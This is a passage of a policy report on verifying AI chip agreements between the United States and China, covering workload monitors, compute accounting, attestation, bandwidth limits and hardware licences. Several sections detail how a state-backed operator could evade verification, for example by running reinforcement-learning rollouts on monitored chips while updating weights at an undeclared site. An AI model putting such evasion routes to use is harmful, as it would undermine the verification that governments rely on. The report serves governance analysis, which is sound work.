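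These figures come from simulated power data, because data-centre operators don't publish real measurements at this scale. The method detects only training that synchronises its chips, and some inference produces a similar pattern of power use, such as a group of servers dedicated to prefill. Chinese companies might well run such groups if they split prefill and decode between different chips.

### Why rollouts are the hard case

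All of these methods look for signs that the chip is changing a model's weights. In RL, the chips that generate rollouts don't do that. In the StepFun experiment, the H20 site generated rollouts, so a monitor there would have found no backward pass or optimizer update. Each machine took in prompts and wrote out answers, as it would for a chatbot. The work counted as training only because the answers went to H800s at a second site.

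Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Kimpson lists RL rollouts among the workloads tested. Some of Rahman and Tajdari's disguised runs mixed training with inference, but in those runs the monitored machine also changed the weights. Since rollouts are inference, testing a monitor on them would be useful mainly to confirm that it labels them as inference, as expected.

This also affects any limit on the size of a training run. If a developer kept one in four rollouts for training, a verifier that counted only the operations used for updates would miss more than half of the operations in RL.

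A monitor could find some clues outside the chip, because the site that generates rollouts needs a fresh copy of the model in every cycle. For a model with 72 billion two-byte weights, each copy is 144 gigabytes, while 1,024 rollouts of 20,000 tokens come to less than 0.1 gigabytes of text. The StepFun team's estimates imply a cycle of roughly eight minutes, so new weights would arrive more than 150 times a day. A chatbot service has no reason to replace its model that often. If the developer did all the work at one site, no weights would enter or leave the site, but the chips doing the updates should show the usual signs of training.

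Synthetic data and distillation leave fewer clues, because the model that writes the text can stay the same for months.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

In compute accounting, a verifier can ask the operator to account for all of the chips' time, rather than judging what each chip is doing at each moment. The operator keeps a register of every job, and the verifier confirms as many entries as possible. They then compare the total with what the site's chips could have done. The site passes if the time left over is too little for a forbidden training run.

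The more chips there are, the stricter the monitoring has to be. Ten thousand H20s provide about 88 million chip-hours a year. If the operator could prove what happened in 95% of those hours, the other 5% would still allow about 9 × 10²³ operations at 40% utilisation, just under the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. With 1.3 million H20s, the same 5% would allow 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

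*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) estimates that the register would take less than a year to set up. But it points out that the amount of work declared may not match the amount done. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory might take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. The verifier has to allow for such differences without leaving room for hidden work.

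To confirm an entry, the verifier can re-run part of the job in another data centre and compare the results. Checking a sample of entries is enough, so the checks need little computing power. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would expose it with 96% probability, however large the site.

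However, re-running requires the operator's code and weights, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Both governments would have to believe that the second data centre couldn't leak them, and developing one they both trust is estimated to take one to five years. The results also have to match, but small rounding differences normally appear between runs. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has published software for its V4 model that removes these differences, reportedly with little loss of speed.

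Re-running rollouts would confirm that the inference took place exactly as declared, but it wouldn't reveal that the inference was for training if the operator had declared it as a service for customers. An agreement could partly close this gap by allowing only named models with fixed weights. RL changes the weights every cycle, so the declared model would soon give different answers from the ones on record. A company generating synthetic data with an unchanged model would still pass the check.

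### Recording what enters and leaves

A verifier also needs to know that the operator's records are genuine. Cankaya and colleagues propose fitting a device to every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes a hash of everything that passes through the cable. A hash is a short fingerprint that would change if the data changed but doesn't reveal the data. The verifier keeps the hashes while the operator keeps the data, and the verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for re-running.

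Optical splitters divide the light in a fibre, giving each side its own copy of the signal. Each side can then check the other's equipment, so the design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

Storing the records would be affordable. In the worst case, a site with 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second would produce 1,260 petabytes of records a year. The hard drives to hold them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of the site. The researchers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they had only a design when they published.

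The device sits at the edge of the site, so it can't show what the chips do inside. It is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from getting out, but it doesn't fully succeed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator with 200,000 chips could, at worst, smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days by hiding it in ordinary output. Exact re-runs should greatly reduce this leak.

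The recording would help a monitor detect rollouts at a separate site because it would include each delivery of new weights. It would not show where the answers went, because the device records the content of messages but not the connection details.

### Signed reports from the chip

Attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a chip. The chip uses the key to sign a report about the software it is running, and a verifier anywhere can check the signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that such reports could cover how much computing a job used, what data went into it and where a model was running, without exposing the model.

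Nvidia's H100 already has a version of this for cloud customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, it did not yet cover jobs that span several chips, and that making it reliable enough for governments would take further research. The paper cites estimates that developing on-chip governance features would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

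*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a quicker option: sealing existing chips in a box with a secure processor that monitors them. The box would destroy the chips if anyone opened it. One version could be ready in less than two years.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out the obvious weakness of attestation, which is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Chinese officials already suspected Nvidia of putting hidden controls in the H20. Washington would also have to trust that nobody in China had opened a chip and copied its key.

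Song's alternative is a mathematical proof that a particular answer came from a particular model. Anyone can check the proof in a fraction of a second without seeing the weights, but producing one took seven and a half minutes for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. These proofs are meant for customers who want to be sure they are getting the model they paid for. They don't show which chips did the work or what else those chips were doing, so they can't replace compute accounting.

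| Method | Readiness | Cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying work from chip counters | Works in tests on up to eight chips | Almost none while running | Readings that the owner can't falsify |
| Compute accounting | Under a year for the register | Mostly the cost of checking entries | A full count of the site's chips |
| Re-running declared work | One to five years | A small share of the original computing | A data centre that both sides trust |
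| Recording traffic | Design only | Up to €22.5 million a year in storage per 100,000 chips | Control over every cable out of the site |
| Attestation | About two to eight years | New chips or sealed boxes | The manufacturer's keys and resistance to tampering |

### When the operator has a state behind it

Every method in the table depends on something the site's owner can interfere with. A company that cheats risks a raid by its own government, but in China the government might be the one that wants the training run. It could control the guards, the cables and the electricity supply, and it could spare the computing power to disguise the run.

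*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumed that making training look like inference might slow it by only about 20%, which a state could easily accept. Later experiments suggest a larger slowdown. Kimpson and colleagues report that the four disguises tested by Gargiulo and Kulp reduced a chip's training speed by between 28 and 69%. But a developer willing to pay 2.6 times as much to pre-train on H20s might accept this slowdown too.

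Foreign inspectors could limit the owner's control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends cameras inside data centres to show that nobody is moving chips or tampering with the monitoring equipment. It also suggests looking for secret sites with satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections, but says a well-hidden site would be hard to find this way.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that accounting for nearly all the work in a data centre can show that no large forbidden workload ran there, but can't rule one out elsewhere. China has Huawei's chips and a large stock of smuggled ones, none of which would come with an American monitor. If one chip in six were used to update the model's weights, as at Alibaba, a developer could keep those chips at an unmonitored site and generate rollouts on thousands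 of monitored H20s, each of which would correctly report that it was running inference.

The two taxonomies of governance methods published in 2026 suggest that these methods would work poorly against this kind of opponent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates workload classification as ready to use where the operator cooperates, but finds that the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. It also warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) argues that governments need ways to oversee inference as well, because so much of a model's ability now comes from computing done after training. Of the 20 methods it reviews, 15 use technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. Ansari wrote both papers, so the second is not independent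 support for the first.

O'Gara and colleagues see monitoring as a possible substitute for some export controls, since a government that knew what chips were doing would worry less about where they were. But they add that a government might need extremely high confidence in the monitoring before it relaxed existing controls. The experiments so far don't provide that confidence for chips in a Chinese data centre.

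A monitor comes closer to telling training from inference on chips that a Chinese company rents abroad. The data centre's owner controls the machines and the customer controls only its own programs, so the owner can read Nvidia's counters without worrying that the customer has falsified them. A data centre in Malaysia could start doing this now. This monitoring would catch an ordinary training run, but reinforcement learning rollouts would still look like inference. Enforcing the November rule's exemption for recommender systems would also require a different classifier to tell a recommender from a language model.

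## Can chips be restricted to inference?

A hardware limit could make training impractical without having to detect it. The simplest design slows the links between chips without changing the chips themselves. Training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions receives and sends little more than text.

### Fast links inside, slow links outside

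*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* contains the most detailed proposal for restricting chips to inference. An operator would divide its chips into groups of about 128. Chips within a group could communicate at full speed, often more than 400 gigabits a second, but each group's link to everything outside it would carry only 1 megabit a second. Inspectors and security cameras would monitor the cables and switches, so no outsider would need to see the operator's code, weights or data. The scheme would work with existing chips and, by the paper's estimate, would take less than two years to develop.

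Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, mostly in groups of 128 H100s. The changes that each group shares after a training step, called gradients, fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A step took about 6.2 seconds, so each group would have to send and receive 131 gigabytes a second. If the same group only processed prompts, it would take in about 40,000 tokens a second, or 85 kilobytes a second at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as taking in prompts.

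Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo narrow this gap. The paper assumes that groups could share their gradients 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would reduce the required bandwidth to 13 megabytes per second (MB/s). The proposed limit of 1 Mbit/s, or 125 KB/s, would still make this kind of training about 100 times slower.

A developer could also give each group different layers of the model, so the groups would pass along intermediate results for each token instead of gradients. At 125 KB/s, a model designed for this could train on about 12.5 tokens a second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's training.

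The gap between the bandwidth needed for inference and for training is smaller with newer chips, because they generate text faster. Suppose a group of 128 chips generates 256,000 tokens a second, which is about 1 MB/s at four bytes per token. Training a model with a trillion two-byte weights and exchanging gradients every 30 seconds would take about 67 GB/s, or 65,000 times as much. If the low-communication methods again cut this by a factor of 10,000, training would need only 6.7 MB/s. A limit just high enough for the text would then slow training about sevenfold instead of a hundredfold. Compressing the text would allow a tighter limit, but the safety margin under these assumptions is much smaller than in the Llama example.

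*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* presents its 1 Mbit/s as an illustration and raises several problems with it:

- **Loading the model.** Llama's weights would take about 75 days to enter a group. The paper suggests a switch that opens a fast link occasionally, for instance every 48 hours.
- **Pictures and video.** These are much larger than text, so some groups might have to do without them or accept closer supervision.
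- **Hidden connections.** A concealed radio as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for distributed training. Each group might need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals.
- **Reversal.** A government that left the agreement could simply replace the network equipment.
- **Training that is mostly inference.** If most of the work goes into generating data, the slow links won't prevent it.

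The fast link needs as much supervision as the slow one. If it opened in both directions every 48 hours, the groups could use it to merge their separately trained models. At 30 seconds per step, they would do 5,760 steps between merges. In experiments on a model with 1.1 billion weights, merging every 500 steps caused some loss of quality. Merging every 5,760 would therefore probably work badly, but a developer with no better option might try it.

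### Building the limit into the chip

The network design borrows from a proposal by researchers at RAND to sell chips in a "fixed set", in which each chip can communicate quickly only with chosen other chips. If the limit were built into the chip, rewiring the data centre wouldn't remove it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the traffic between chips, which could prevent a chip from joining a larger cluster without permission.

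No chip restricted to inference exists, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the idea as speculative. It also describes a proposal, which grew out of a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security, to keep communication between an approved group of chips and the outside below 1 GB/s. That limit would be far too loose to prevent training. If it applied to each chip, a group of 128 could exchange up to 128 GB/s with the outside, almost enough to train Llama in the ordinary way. If it applied to the whole group, it would still allow low-communication training methods.

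### New weights for reinforcement learning

A limit on outgoing data alone would not stop a group from generating rollouts for reinforcement learning (RL). The group sends out only text, which the limit has to allow, and only the new weights coming in are large.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doesn't work out this case, but the arithmetic is simple. The table shows how long it takes to deliver a terabyte of new weights, or a 10-gigabyte update, at three link speeds.

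| Link into the group | 1 terabyte | 10 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s (a basic office network cable) | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
| 8 Mbit/s (enough for 256,000 tokens a second) | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 22 hours |

A 1 Gbit/s limit would slow RL without stopping it. At that speed, a group could receive about 11 complete sets of weights a day. The StepFun experiment needed new weights roughly every eight minutes, so the link would make each cycle about 17 times as long. A run of 1,000 updates would take three months instead of six days. But the chips could keep generating with the old weights while the new ones arrived, and the developer could learn from more rollouts in each update.

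The tighter limits would make complete deliveries impractical. The developer would have to wait for the fast link instead. At one delivery every 48 hours, 1,000 updates would take five and a half years.

However, a developer doesn't have to replace all the weights. It could train only a small set of added weights, as in Tencent's lighter fine-tuning method for Hunyuan-Large. If the added weights were 1% of the size of a one-terabyte model, each update would be 10 gigabytes, and sending 1,000 updates at 8 Mbit/s would take about four months. Such updates can't change the model as freely, but a model learns relatively little from each RL rollout, so the developer may not lose much. Compression would help too. One method cited in the paper shrank gradients 117-fold without harming fine-tuning.

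### Models that fit inside one group

A slow outside link doesn't limit training that takes place entirely inside one group. A group of 128 H20s has about 12 terabytes of memory. At 16 bytes per weight, that is enough to train a model with up to 770 billion weights, not counting the memory needed for intermediate results. The group could generate its own rollouts, score them and update the model without any large transfer over the outside link.

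Arithmetic speed would limit training on a group of 128 chips. At 40% utilisation, 128 H20s would need 4.2 years to do 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run. The same number of H200s would need seven and a half months, and 128 Rubin chips about eight weeks. Pre-training a leading model would take any of these groups far longer, but the times are short enough for a lot of reinforcement learning on an existing model.

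Smaller groups would prevent some of this. The best models of 2024 fitted on about ten chips, so a group of 16 could still have run them. But larger groups run models more efficiently, and newer models need more memory, so a limit that shrank the groups as chips improved would also make inference more expensive.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design would make the sealed box enforce rules as well as monitor the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. An added "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can block the chip from operating. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, and it can also disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

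The guarantee processor follows rules in its software. The owner, a government or a group of governments could set these rules, which might limit the total computing used to train a model or require a licence for any job above a certain size. The processor could also require a software update every three months and shut down the chip if none arrived. Governments could then change a rule without replacing the hardware, which they can't do with a fixed limit on speed or memory.

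FlexHEG could block an ordinary training run on the chips it controls. But its guarantee processor couldn't distinguish RL rollouts from inference, so it would also need a rule about weights. Petrie and colleagues describe encrypting a model so that only approved devices can run it. A similar rule might restrict each chip to weights on an approved list, which would stop a developer from loading new weights every few minutes during RL training. However, Chinese companies would also need approval each time they improved a chatbot, and they would ask who controlled the list.

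Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has published how much performance is lost when all of a chip's data passes through another processor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a sealed unit for existing chips would take one to three years, and that new chips with stronger protection would take two to five, including the time to replace older chips. Fitting the sealed units in China would require access to every server there, and Beijing would have little reason to allow this for the 1.5 million H20s it already has.

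### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital key. CNAS (2024) proposed a security module on the chip that would need a new key from the manufacturer or a regulator at regular intervals. In RAND's version, called offline licensing, a chip whose licence has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. An H100 would then do about 10 trillion operations a second, a fifteenth of what an H20 can do.

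The hardware could be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 security blocks spread across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Each block controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs and has an allowance that falls with use. When the allowance runs out, the block introduces errors until it gets a new licence. No single enclosure protects the blocks, but someone trying to defeat the system would have to disable thousands of them.

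A licence, even one for a fixed number of operations, would let the buyer use the chips for either training or inference. Licensing would still be useful because the issuer could penalise a company by refusing to renew its licence if it turned inspectors away or a monitor detected forbidden training.

Intel already charges customers to unlock features of its processors, so the commercial idea is familiar. A version that could withstand tampering by a state with physical access to the chips still needs research. Existing Nvidia chips can check that their built-in software comes from Nvidia, which might support a weaker licence. But an owner in China could decline to install the software that enforces it, so in practice this is a proposal for future chips.

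### Slowing down training itself

A chip could also detect a forbidden kind of work and slow it down. Nvidia tried this in 2021 with gaming cards that ran at about half speed when they mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 miners had bypassed it entirely. These miners were ordinary commercial users with far fewer resources than a state.

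The equivalent for AI would be to slow the backward pass or the optimizer update. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a suggestion that a licence could set maximum values for the H100's built-in activity counters. This would require extra circuitry, and engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to withstand tampering by the chip's owner. Nobody has shown a working version for AI training.

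Designers could go further and leave out operations that training needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that some inference chips already lack operations for the backward pass, which would probably be enough to hinder an ordinary company. But a capable state could approximate the missing operations or do them on other chips. The paper estimates that a true inference-only chip would take two years or more to develop, and warns that making one may be "effectively impossible".

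Either kind of chip could still generate rollouts at full speed. A developer with H800s to update the weights would hardly notice the restriction.

| Design | Stage of development | Works on chips already made? | Effect on RL rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow network links around a group | Under two years, mostly with existing technology | Yes | Delays new weights |
| Limit built into the chip | No such chip exists | No | Delays new weights |
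| FlexHEG | Research; one to five years | Only as an added sealed unit | None, unless it restricts which weights can run |
| Expiring licence | Commercial versions for other purposes | A weak version at best | None until the licence expires |
| Slowing training | Tried on cryptocurrency mining | Possibly through software, which owners can remove | None |

### Chinese suspicion of controls inside chips

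On 31 July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Its chief security officer, David Reber, then wrote that the chips shouldn't have kill switches either, because hackers could exploit those switches.

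FlexHEG and expiring licences would worry Beijing more, because they would openly include a way to shut down the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and accepts that a suspicious government might insist on a completely new design. The United States and China could develop one together and justify each choice to the other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each side could also build one layer of the enclosure.

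Two processors would raise the overhead, perhaps from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Factories would also need supervision. If inspectors took apart one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. All this would require far more cooperation than the two governments have discussed. Slow network links are easier to trust because they add nothing to the chip, but they require foreign inspectors or cameras in Chinese data centres.

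Some Americans want to make hardware controls a condition of export. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, lists fixed sets, bandwidth limits and offline licensing among the features that could qualify a chip as secure. The proposal would keep the existing controls and extend them to less secure chips, so it offers China no relief in return.

Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to keep track of advanced chips after export. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, said Nvidia's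 representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing.

Nvidia has since begun some tracking of its own. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 30 November that companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia's chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free and aimed at smuggling and diversion. Because Fleet Intelligence is software, it works on chips already in use.

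The Chip Security Act has wide support. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the bill on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), and Bill Huizenga's office gave the vote as 42–0 (*Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*). In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other measures to the annual defence bill. China objected, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

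Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support for the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders needed only Scott's approval to attach the measures to the defence bill. The bill had not become law as of 4 December.

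The other two measures wouldn't add controls to the chips themselves. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment.

As Faisal describes them, none of the three would make a chip limit what its buyer can compute. But the Chip Security Act could make American chips harder to sell in China, since Beijing questioned Nvidia in 2025 partly because of tracking features that American lawmakers had only proposed.

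## Which bargain could keep the two apart?

Neither a monitor nor a hardware limit can reliably tell reinforcement learning (RL) from ordinary inference, so a deal has to limit something else, such as the type or number of chips, where they run, or China's total computing power.

| Design | What it stops | What RL does to it | What someone must verify | What China gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limit per chip | Sales of the chips best suited to pre-training | Permitted chips generate rollouts well | Specifications, before shipping | As many permitted chips as it will buy, for any use |
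| Cap on chips sold | Growth beyond a fixed number | Little, since the cap also limits rollouts | Sales, resale and smuggling | A fixed number of chips, for any use |
| Cap on cluster size | Ordinary pre-training at one site | Many small sites can generate rollouts | The size of every site and its links to others | Nearly all everyday inference |
| Renting abroad | Ordinary training, if the provider watches for it | Rollouts look like customer service | Customers and their use, outside China | Capacity that others can withdraw |
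| Sales to monitored inference sites | Ordinary training at those sites | Rollouts look like customer service | Use of the chips, inside China | Its own chips, under foreign inspection |
| Cap on total compute | Any use beyond the total | Little, since the cap also limits rollouts | Every AI chip in China, including Huawei's and smuggled ones | Certainty about the limit, but less room for growth |

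The two caps on quantity remain effective against RL because they apply regardless of how the chips are used. A government that wants protection against RL therefore has to limit inference too, which selling inference chips was meant to avoid. The other four designs allow more inference, and so more of the rollouts used in RL.

A performance limit needs no cooperation from China once the chips have left, but China commits to nothing in return. Combining it with a cap on the number of chips sold is probably the best Washington can do alone, since officials can check both at the point of sale. A cap on total compute is much harder, because the two governments would first have to agree on how many chips China has, and public estimates differ widely.

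A cap on cluster size separates pre-training from inference most neatly, if it is low enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements, two of which would ban clusters above a certain speed. Miotti's limit is 10¹⁹ operations a second (roughly 10,000 H100s) and Aguirre's is 10²⁰ (roughly 100,000). Even at the lower limit, one site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in nine and a half months at 40% utilisation. A ban above 10¹⁷, the speed at which Miotti's proposal starts to regulate clusters, would allow about 675 H20s per site. Those chips would need 79 years for the same run, but they could hold 84 copies of a model with 600 billion one-byte weights.

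Small sites are hard to police, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small ones. A million H20s in groups of 675 would fill nearly 1,500 sites. Scher and colleagues want to move chips into a few large facilities instead, because inspectors can't watch so many sites.

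### Renting instead of selling

Rented chips stay in a data centre outside China, and Chinese companies use them over the internet. The provider can check who its customers are, read the chips' activity counters, record how often new weights arrive and end the service the same day, while a seller can only refuse the next order.

The provider could also run the models itself. A Chinese company would hand over its weights once and then send only prompts, so it couldn't load new weights every few minutes, as the usual form of RL requires. It could still train another model on the answers. The company would have to trust a foreign firm with its weights and its users' data, though developers that already publish their weights would have less to lose.

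Checking customers is harder for inference than for training. Ansari explains that identity checks suit a few large customers with long training jobs, whereas inference involves many small requests, often from other programs. A developer could spread its rollouts across several resellers. The arrangement also depends on the provider being honest.

Leicht finds renting an elegant way to ban exports while letting Nvidia keep earning money, but it is unattractive to Beijing because the provider can cut off access. The November 2026 rule on remote access gave large existing suppliers only 90 days to get a licence, which shows how quickly the terms can change.

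The rule still lets a data centre rent up to about 758 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications for more case by case. Washington could therefore approve large rentals for inference only. A licence might name the models a customer may run and require the provider to report new weights or signs of training. The bureau has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter chip controls on countries that tolerate evasion, which gives host governments a reason to help.

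Such licences would be easier to enforce than any deal that depends on inspections in China, and Washington could start issuing them without Beijing's agreement. They are a weak offer to Beijing, however. A treaty could make the supply more dependable by listing the grounds for cutting it off and guaranteeing, say, a year's notice. But the United States would then have to keep supplying a customer for a year after catching it cheating.

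### The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose

Scher and colleagues have written the most developed agreement that permits inference but limits training. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. *How to Catch a GPU* lists no other proposal with a numerical limit on post-training.

Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Scher and colleagues chose this rule because many strong models are already public. Nobody can stop people from running them, but governments might be able to prevent large changes to them. The limit on post-training is strict. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If the base model for V3.2 took a similar amount, V3.2's post-training used more than 3 × 10²³, at least three times the limit.

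RL counts as training under the draft, but the definitions don't settle whether the operations that generate rollouts count towards the limit. This makes a large difference. If inspectors counted only the updates, a developer that kept one rollout in four could do 2.3 × 10²³ operations of RL and still comply.

Companies would keep their existing chips and could use them to run existing models. Within 120 days, however, governments would have to register every group of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s and place it in a declared facility. If only speed counted, an operator could keep 106 H20 inference chips outside the system, but the memory test lowers that limit to 13. A company with two ordinary eight-chip H20 servers in one building would therefore have to declare them.

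Before starting a training run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspectors could monitor every declared facility with cameras, measure its power and network traffic, and re-run declared work. If they still couldn't rule out forbidden training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

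The draft also presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, which would let the buyer make chips for years. The United States wouldn't have to sell China anything, but if China joined, the arrangement would come close to an exchange of chips for limits on training.

The draft rests partly on Scher and colleagues' view that running the models of August 2025 would do little to advance AI research. They warned that inference would need controls too if that changed. Their view looked weaker a year later, when teams of AI agents were producing original mathematics. The draft doesn't limit the use of longer reasoning or repeated attempts to get more out of a model. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴, the draft's limit, if enough compute goes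 to inference.

Better training methods would also weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. They propose banning research into better training methods, including ways to train across scattered sites. A simpler deal over chips would probably not restrict research, so its limit would have to fall every year to have the same effect.

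### One deal worked through

Suppose the United States sold China a million H20s, worth about $12 billion at 2025 prices. In return, China would promise that no Chinese developer would use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, including the operations used to generate rollouts. The chips would go to 20 declared sites that could only run models. The limit is a fifth of what Grok 4's training used but about 33 times what DeepSeek-V3's used, so Chinese developers could still build strong models.

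Without monitoring, the million H20s could reach the limit in 20 days at 40% utilisation. In a year they could do 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations. To rule out a forbidden run within the year, inspectors would have to confirm what the chips did for most of that time:

*share of chip time to confirm = 1 − (training limit ÷ operations the chips could do in a year)*

For this deal, the share is about 95%. If the United States sold only 100,000 H20s, it would be 46%. Negotiators can therefore make inspections easier by selling fewer chips or by raising the limit, which would give China less inference capacity or the United States less protection. (A patient developer could spread a run over several years, so the real requirement is somewhat higher.)

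Inspectors would need to do at least the following:

- Check the chips' serial numbers on arrival and install cameras to show that none leave.
- Register the weights of every model on the sites, and allow replacements only on a fixed schedule, such as once a month.
- Record the data that enters each site and compare the chips' power use with the declared work.
- Re-run a random sample of answers, using the registered weights, in a data centre that both governments trust.
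- Visit suspected sites elsewhere in China at short notice.

The visits elsewhere are essential because China already has enough chips to break the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take six months on the equivalent of 16,000 H100s, less than 1% of China's AI compute at the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A developer could therefore try to split the run among smaller sites. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* likewise concludes that a system built around new, monitored chips would have to register large stocks of older ones.

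A breach through RL might begin with an existing model like DeepSeek-R1, which uses about 37 billion weights for each token. The developer declares 100,000 of the H20s as a coding service and uses them to generate rollouts. They produce 5.8 trillion tokens a day at the speed Ant Group measured. The developer keeps one rollout in four and sends those to an undeclared site, where about 9,500 H800s use them to update the model. Together, the two sites pass 10²⁶ operations after about 130 days. This run would be far larger than Alibaba's on 3,000 chips, so the developer would also have to solve new engineering problems.

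Inspectors would have a good chance of catching this version. With a new model every eight minutes, as in the StepFun experiment, 600 gigabytes of weights would enter the service's sites 180 times a day. The developer could make the traffic less obvious by sending only a small set of added weights each time, but the answers would no longer match those of the registered model, and re-running a sample would expose the change.

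So the developer might leave the registered weights alone, use the H20s to generate millions of solutions with the approved model, and use the H800s to train a copy on the best ones. Every re-run would still match, because the registered weights would not have changed. At the next monthly replacement, the developer could register the improved copy and start again. This would be a slow form of RL, with one round a month, and the deal's schedule would allow each change of weights.

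The requests might still look odd if a customer submitted the same problem dozens of times, or sent mostly questions whose answers a program can check. But honest customers do this too, because repeated attempts give better results. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to read the prompts and find out what happened to the answers after they left the site, which would mean monitoring Chinese companies' ordinary business.

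If inspectors did find a breach, Washington could stop delivering chips but couldn't take back those already in China. It would therefore do better to deliver 250,000 chips a year for four years than a million at once, although its leverage would still end with the last shipment. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a country that leaves would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. They also mention devices that would let each country shut down the other's chips, but Beijing's response to alleged backdoors in the H20 suggests it would refuse them.

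This deal would make it hard to pre-train a large model on the chips sold, but would do much less to prevent RL. It would also be hard to negotiate because it limits only China. Beijing would probably demand the same limit on American developers, some of whom have already exceeded it.

### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

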